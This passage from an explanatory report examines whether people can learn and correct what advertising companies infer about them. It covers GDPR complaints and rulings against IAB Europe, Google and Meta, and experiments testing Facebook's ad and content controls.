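Panoptykon also relied on a 2018 ruling by the EU Court of Justice. The court held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community shared responsibility for the notes its members took about people they visited, even if it never saw the notes, because it organised the visits. Panoptykon argued that IAB Europe organises auctions in much the same way.

IAB Europe had a stronger point about proof. The complaint doesn't identify any auction in which a company misused Szymielewicz's data. It argues that auctions are so common that her data must regularly pass through them, and that she can't be more specific because nobody has told her which companies hold which data. The catch-22 that blocked the access requests also made the complaint harder to prove.

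### The Belgian case

The Polish authority referred the complaints to Belgium and Ireland, where IAB Europe and Google have their European headquarters. Belgium's data protection authority combined all the complaints against IAB Europe into one case about the consent framework. This case was narrower than Panoptykon's challenge to the auction as a whole. The framework turns people's choices in a cookie pop-up into a short code, the TC String, which advertising companies read. Szymielewicz and Iwańska give the example of a shopper who accepts tracking on an online pharmacy's site and later looks up low-fat recipes elsewhere. The pharmacy can follow the shopper there and buy space to advertise slimming supplements, and the shopper may never connect the advertisement with the earlier click.

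In February 2022 the Belgian authority decided that IAB Europe was a controller for these codes and that the framework breached the GDPR. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered changes. The Panoptykon Foundation lists its own complaint among those that led to the decision. IAB Europe appealed to a court in Brussels, which referred questions to the Court of Justice, and Panoptykon intervened there. In March 2024, in case C-604/22, the Court ruled that a TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that IAB Europe could be a joint controller without access to the data itself, but was not automatically responsible for what other companies later did with people's data.

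In May 2025, the Brussels court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds, but it reached much the same conclusions about the consent codes and upheld the fine. It did not hold IAB Europe responsible for all the processing in OpenRTB auctions. The road-builder defence therefore failed for the framework but largely succeeded for the auction. The case was about a code that records what people have agreed to, and nobody gained access to inferred data through it.

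### The Irish inquiry

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Google's ad exchange in May 2019. Law Society Gazette's *DPC to probe Google data use* (2019) says the inquiry covers transparency, data minimisation and how long Google keeps data. Google promised to cooperate and, as TechCentral reported, said its authorised buyers were subject to "stringent policies and standards".

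Ryan sued the regulator over its handling of his 2018 complaint and lost. According to Echo Live's *Court dismisses academic's challenge against DPC over investigation into Google complaint*, the Court of Appeal found that the regulator could finish its own inquiry before turning to his complaint. Panoptykon's complaint is presumably waiting too. Panoptykon also helped coordinate complaints in six more EU countries, including Croatia and Romania. Metro US's *Google adtech firms hit* reports that the groups behind them urged the national authorities to work with Ireland and Belgium.

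One of the three Irish commissioners expected preliminary conclusions in the first quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says*. No final decision appears to have followed by early December 2026, more than seven years after the inquiry into Google's ad exchange began. In September 2026, the regulator fined Google €403 million in a separate inquiry into its handling of location data between 2018 and 2020, and Google is challenging the fine. That inquiry began in February 2020, nine months after the ad exchange inquiry, according to Rijo (2026) in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 2,951 days after demanding an urgent answer*.

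A ruling against Google's ad exchange could reduce the data bidders receive and how long Google keeps it. To see what bidders had already inferred about them, people would probably still have to find the right cookie number and ask each bidder separately.

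## Can Facebook users see and change what it infers?

Facebook can identify people more easily than data brokers can, because its users log in. By 2019 it also showed them part of their profile. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* describes two tools Facebook introduced: a page listing the attributes it had inferred about a user, and a "why am I seeing this?" button on each advertisement. Szymielewicz and Iwańska called this disclosure incomplete in their Polish report. Researchers who ran their own ad campaigns to test the button had found its explanations often incomplete and sometimes misleading. The list of attributes was also not easy to find. In *Worried about your health?*, Wróblewska (2023) gives phone users six steps for reaching it.

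The list consists mostly of "interests", which Facebook says it derives from activity such as the pages people like and the ads they click. In Szymielewicz's terms, the likes are shared data, the clicks are observed and the interest is inferred. Facebook has disputed that an interest reveals anything about the person. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness submitted inflammatory test ads aimed at people in Northern Ireland with an interest in Protestantism or the Catholic Church. Open Rights Group's *Bad Ads* (2025) recounts that Facebook accepted all of them, though Global Witness withdrew them before anyone saw them. A spokesperson said that interests reflect what people do on Facebook, "not their personal attributes". The IAB defended its page categories in a similar way, but the argument is weaker here because Facebook attaches the interest to a person's account.

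### Joanna's advertisements

In 2021 the Panoptykon Foundation tested what happens when someone edits the list. Joanna (a pseudonym), a young Polish mother who was anxious about health and had lost a parent to cancer, complained that Facebook kept showing her ads about serious illness. Working with Piotr Sapieżyński, a research scientist at Northeastern University, the foundation analysed more than 2,000 ads from her newsfeed over two months and sorted them by subject. About one in five concerned health, according to EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021), which works out at six or seven a day. Many of these showed terminally ill children or mentioned fertility problems. Facebook had also given her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology", "genetic disorder" and "spinal muscular atrophy".

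Joanna then used Facebook's controls. When she asked to see fewer ads about parenting, their share fell at first but grew back, and advertisers began reaching her through the interests "Parenting" and "Childcare". When she disabled her health interests, the ads that relied on them stopped, but Facebook inferred new interests, including "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". The ads that troubled her most, about prenatal and infant health, seemed unaffected by these changes. After two months, the number of disturbing ads was almost back to its original level.

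Facebook told the Financial Times that it warns people that "removing interests or hiding topics will not stop every related ad" and therefore offers several ways to improve the ads they see. This is compatible with what Panoptykon found. The dispute is over how much a control should achieve. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) reproduces a help page on which Facebook told users who chose to see less of a topic that "you won't get as many ads about that topic". This promise is consistent with some remaining ads but hard to reconcile with a return to nearly the original number.

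Joanna also sent Facebook an access request asking which data it had used to show her particular ads and to infer her health interests. She had received no meaningful answer by October 2021. Panoptykon does not appear to have made its own request to Facebook or filed a complaint against it over inferred data. Its work on the subject consisted of experiments.

### Targeting and delivery

Panoptykon explains the result by distinguishing ad targeting from ad delivery. In targeting, an advertiser chooses an audience, such as people interested in oncology or all women over 25 in Poland. In delivery, Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. It runs an auction for each slot, where it multiplies each advertiser's bid by its estimate of how likely the person is to respond, and adjusts for the ad's quality.

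Suppose a shoe shop and a charity raising money for a sick child both target all women over 25. The shop offers €2 for a click and the charity offers €1. If Facebook estimates that Joanna has a 1 per cent chance of clicking on the shop's ad and a 4 per cent chance of clicking on the charity's, the shop's bid is worth 2 cents and the charity's is worth 4. The charity wins, although neither advertiser used a health interest to target her. Deleting "oncology" from her list makes no difference unless it brings Facebook's estimate for the charity below 2 per cent, and Facebook can calculate that estimate from her past behaviour without using the list.

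Separate evidence supports this account of delivery. Open Rights Group cites a 2024 study by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern that found Facebook's algorithm skewed the audience for climate ads by age, gender and location when the advertiser had specified none of these. In another case, a journalist saw an ad for a hat that supposedly blocked radiation. The ad was aimed at people interested in "pseudoscience", but the advertiser said it had never chosen that category and that Facebook had applied it.

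But delivery probably doesn't explain everything in Joanna's feed. The new interests gave advertisers new ways to target her, and Panoptykon could not separate the effect of that targeting from the effect of Facebook's own choices. Advertisers can also reach sick people through interests that have nothing to do with health. The Markup's *How Big Pharma Finds Sick Users on Facebook* (2021) found drug ads aimed at people interested in subjects ranging from bourbon to therapy. Facebook later removed health conditions, religion and other sensitive subjects from the categories it offers advertisers, but The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) found that advertisers were still using proxies for them.

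### Suggested posts

In June and July 2023, Joanna took part in a second study, which looked at posts that Facebook marks "suggested for you". No advertiser selects the audience for these posts, so they are better evidence of what Facebook itself chooses to show. She received more than 2,500 of them in just under two months. According to Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023) ("Worried about your health?"), 1,416 were about subjects she had identified as toxic, or about 27 a day. One warned that itchy armpits can have a particularly dangerous cause. She sometimes saw a dozen or more posts in a week about the same accident, murder or death.

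For a week she clicked "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness, then stopped and waited. According to the foundation's press release, the button changed nothing. Open Rights Group reports that the unwanted posts became less frequent for a few days, then more frequent than before.

Sapieżyński's explanation is that Joanna's history still resembled the histories of people who engage with such posts, and that Facebook's algorithm treats engagement as a sign that someone wants more. Clicking the button also counts as engagement. This is a plausible example of the third layer, since other people's behaviour would be outweighing her explicit answer. But Sapieżyński inferred it from what appeared in the feed, without access to the algorithm. Joanna may also have lingered over frightening posts because they frightened her. Facebook would then have had conflicting signals from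 the button and her reading time. Szymielewicz's proposal that companies respect what people tell them would give priority to the button.

Neither study can show how many users have this problem or whether the controls work for most people, because both followed only Joanna, whom Panoptykon chose because she had the problem. Neither compared her with a similar user who left her settings alone, so her health ads could have returned because hospitals or charities started new campaigns during the two months, even if the settings were working. The studies do show that a determined user, with a researcher's help, could follow Facebook's instructions and still not get rid of the content.

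### A randomised test

Castleman and Korolova, computer scientists at Princeton, ran such a test in early 2024. They recruited 201 Facebook users and assigned each to a parenting group, whose members all had a child under ten, or a weight-control group, whose members had all dieted before. They asked a random half of each group to mark "See less" for its topic. The participants submitted 3,868 ads in three rounds about a week apart, and the researchers scored each ad as related (1), somewhat related (0.5) or unrelated (0).

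| Topic | Group | Before | Just after marking | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Marked "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Parenting | Did nothing | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Weight control | Marked "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| Weight control | Did nothing | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

Castleman and Korolova found no statistically significant difference between the groups and conclude that the control is ineffective, which is a little stronger than their numbers support. On both topics, the people who used the control ended up with fewer related ads than those who did nothing, and the gap had moved in their favour since the start. Differences of this size could easily be chance (the p-values were 0.23 and 0.13), but each participant supplied at most 22 ads, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Most participants had seen no ads on their topic at first, so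 the researchers sent them to websites such as WeightWatchers, which report their visitors to Meta, Facebook's parent company. These visits would explain the rise in weight-control ads. The test therefore shows what the control does for people who keep behaving as if the topic interested them, as Joanna arguably did.

Among parents who marked "See less", the share of parenting ads rose from 15.5 to 18.3 per cent for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 18.7 to 4.1 per cent for everyone else. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak after correction for multiple tests. If the difference is real, the control works worst for the people who look most like typical new parents.

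The explanations attached to the ads were not much help. For 67 per cent of the ads for local businesses and services, they gave only generic reasons, such as the user being an adult in the United States. Castleman and Korolova suspect this is because of Advantage+, a Meta tool that finds an audience for advertisers without asking them to name any interests. If an advertiser selects no interest, the "why am I seeing this?" button shows none for the user to switch off.

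### What a copy of the data contains

Facebook users can also download their data, which ought to show more than the settings page. In *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025), two people compared the data they received from seven services, including Facebook, Google and Amazon, in November 2018 and November 2023. Facebook's response had at least 58 folders, with login records going back to 2011 or 2012. It listed advertisers that had supposedly selected the users for their activities or information, though some did not fit the person. Several files on preferences and logged information were new in 2023, but Pöhn and Gruschka think Facebook probably already held such data in 2018.

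The study was about access in general, but it turned up some inferences. LinkedIn's files contained "facts" such as gender or date of birth that the users had never supplied. Amazon's shopping profile described both users as "female" and interested in shoes, though one was a man. Szymielewicz wanted people to be able to correct this kind of mistake, but the files don't show what else the companies have inferred. Pöhn and Gruschka point out that users cannot prove that a response is complete. Amazon's 2023 response included 44 new files with data from 2018 or earlier.

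### Schrems and the Austrian ruling

Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, began trying in 2011 to get all the data Facebook held about him, and sued in 2014 without Panoptykon's involvement. Meta gave him some of the data. It generally referred users to its privacy policy and its download tool, which provided the data Meta considered "relevant".

The Austrian Supreme Court ruled on Schrems's case, 6 Ob 189/24y, on 26 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court gives one man total access to his Meta data*. His organisation, the Vienna privacy group noyb, announced the ruling on 18 December. The court ordered Meta to give him all his personal data by the end of the year, along with the source, recipients and purpose of each item (noyb, *Austrian Supreme Court*, 2025). It also barred Meta from personalising ads for him without valid consent. Meta had argued that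 it did not intentionally use sensitive data, such as data about health or political views, but the court held that the stricter rules for such data apply even if Meta doesn't collect them on purpose or can't separate them from the rest.

The court rejected Meta's claim of trade secrecy because, by noyb's account, Meta had not argued it properly. So the ruling doesn't settle whether a better-argued claim could protect some inferences. It also rests on facts from 2020, when a regional court in Vienna decided the case at first instance. Meta has changed its advertising terms since then, and in late 2023 it began offering European users a choice between paying for a subscription and accepting personalised ads.

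An order to hand over all personal data should cover inferred interests, because the GDPR counts these as personal data. It is less clear whether the order covers a figure like the 4 per cent in the example above, if Facebook calculates it for a single auction and then deletes it. Neither side appears to have published what Meta handed over, so it is unknown whether Schrems received any inferences.

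noyb describes the ruling as if it gave every user the same access, but the order itself concerns only Schrems. Other people can cite it, and an Austrian decision in the legal database JUSLINE already does, in a dispute over missing sick-leave papers and laboratory results. Anyone who wanted the same order against Meta might still have to sue. Schrems's case cost more than €200,000 and won him €500 in damages.

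In August 2025, a few months before the Austrian judgment, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) allowed Meta to withhold some of a user's data. Meta had disabled the man's account for a serious breach of its rules, and in August 2019 he asked for his saved messenger contacts and phone numbers. Meta intended to withhold much of his data but sent him most of it by mistake. It held back material such as the offending content and its staff's assessment of the case. It relied on Article 15(4) of the GDPR, under which giving someone a copy of their data must not harm the rights of others, and argued that disclosure could hurt people who had reported him. The Commission agreed and dismissed his complaint, six years after the request. The case wasn't about advertising inferences, and Meta would struggle to use the same argument for those, since no other user would be harmed if Joanna learned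 that Facebook had linked her to oncology.

### Objecting instead of correcting

Tanya O'Carroll, a British human-rights campaigner, took a different route. In 2017 Facebook began showing her ads about babies and pregnancy before she had told most people that she was pregnant. The inference was correct, so she had nothing to rectify. In 2022 she sued Meta in the High Court in London, relying on the right to object to direct marketing, which Britain kept when it left the EU. (She later voiced Joanna in the English podcast about the 2023 study, according to Wróblewska.)

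Meta argued that its ads are not direct marketing because advertisers target groups of at least 100 people, not individuals. Meta's argument covers how advertisers target ads but omits how Facebook delivers them, which involves picking out individuals. The British data protection regulator sided with O'Carroll, saying targeted online advertising counts as direct marketing.

The two sides settled in March 2025, shortly before the trial. Meta didn't accept O'Carroll's claims but agreed to stop using her personal data to target ads at her. The case concerned inferred data, but the settlement didn't reveal what Meta had inferred about her or require Meta to delete it. Because no court ruled on her argument, other British users can't rely on the case as a precedent. Later that year, Meta began offering them a paid subscription without ads.
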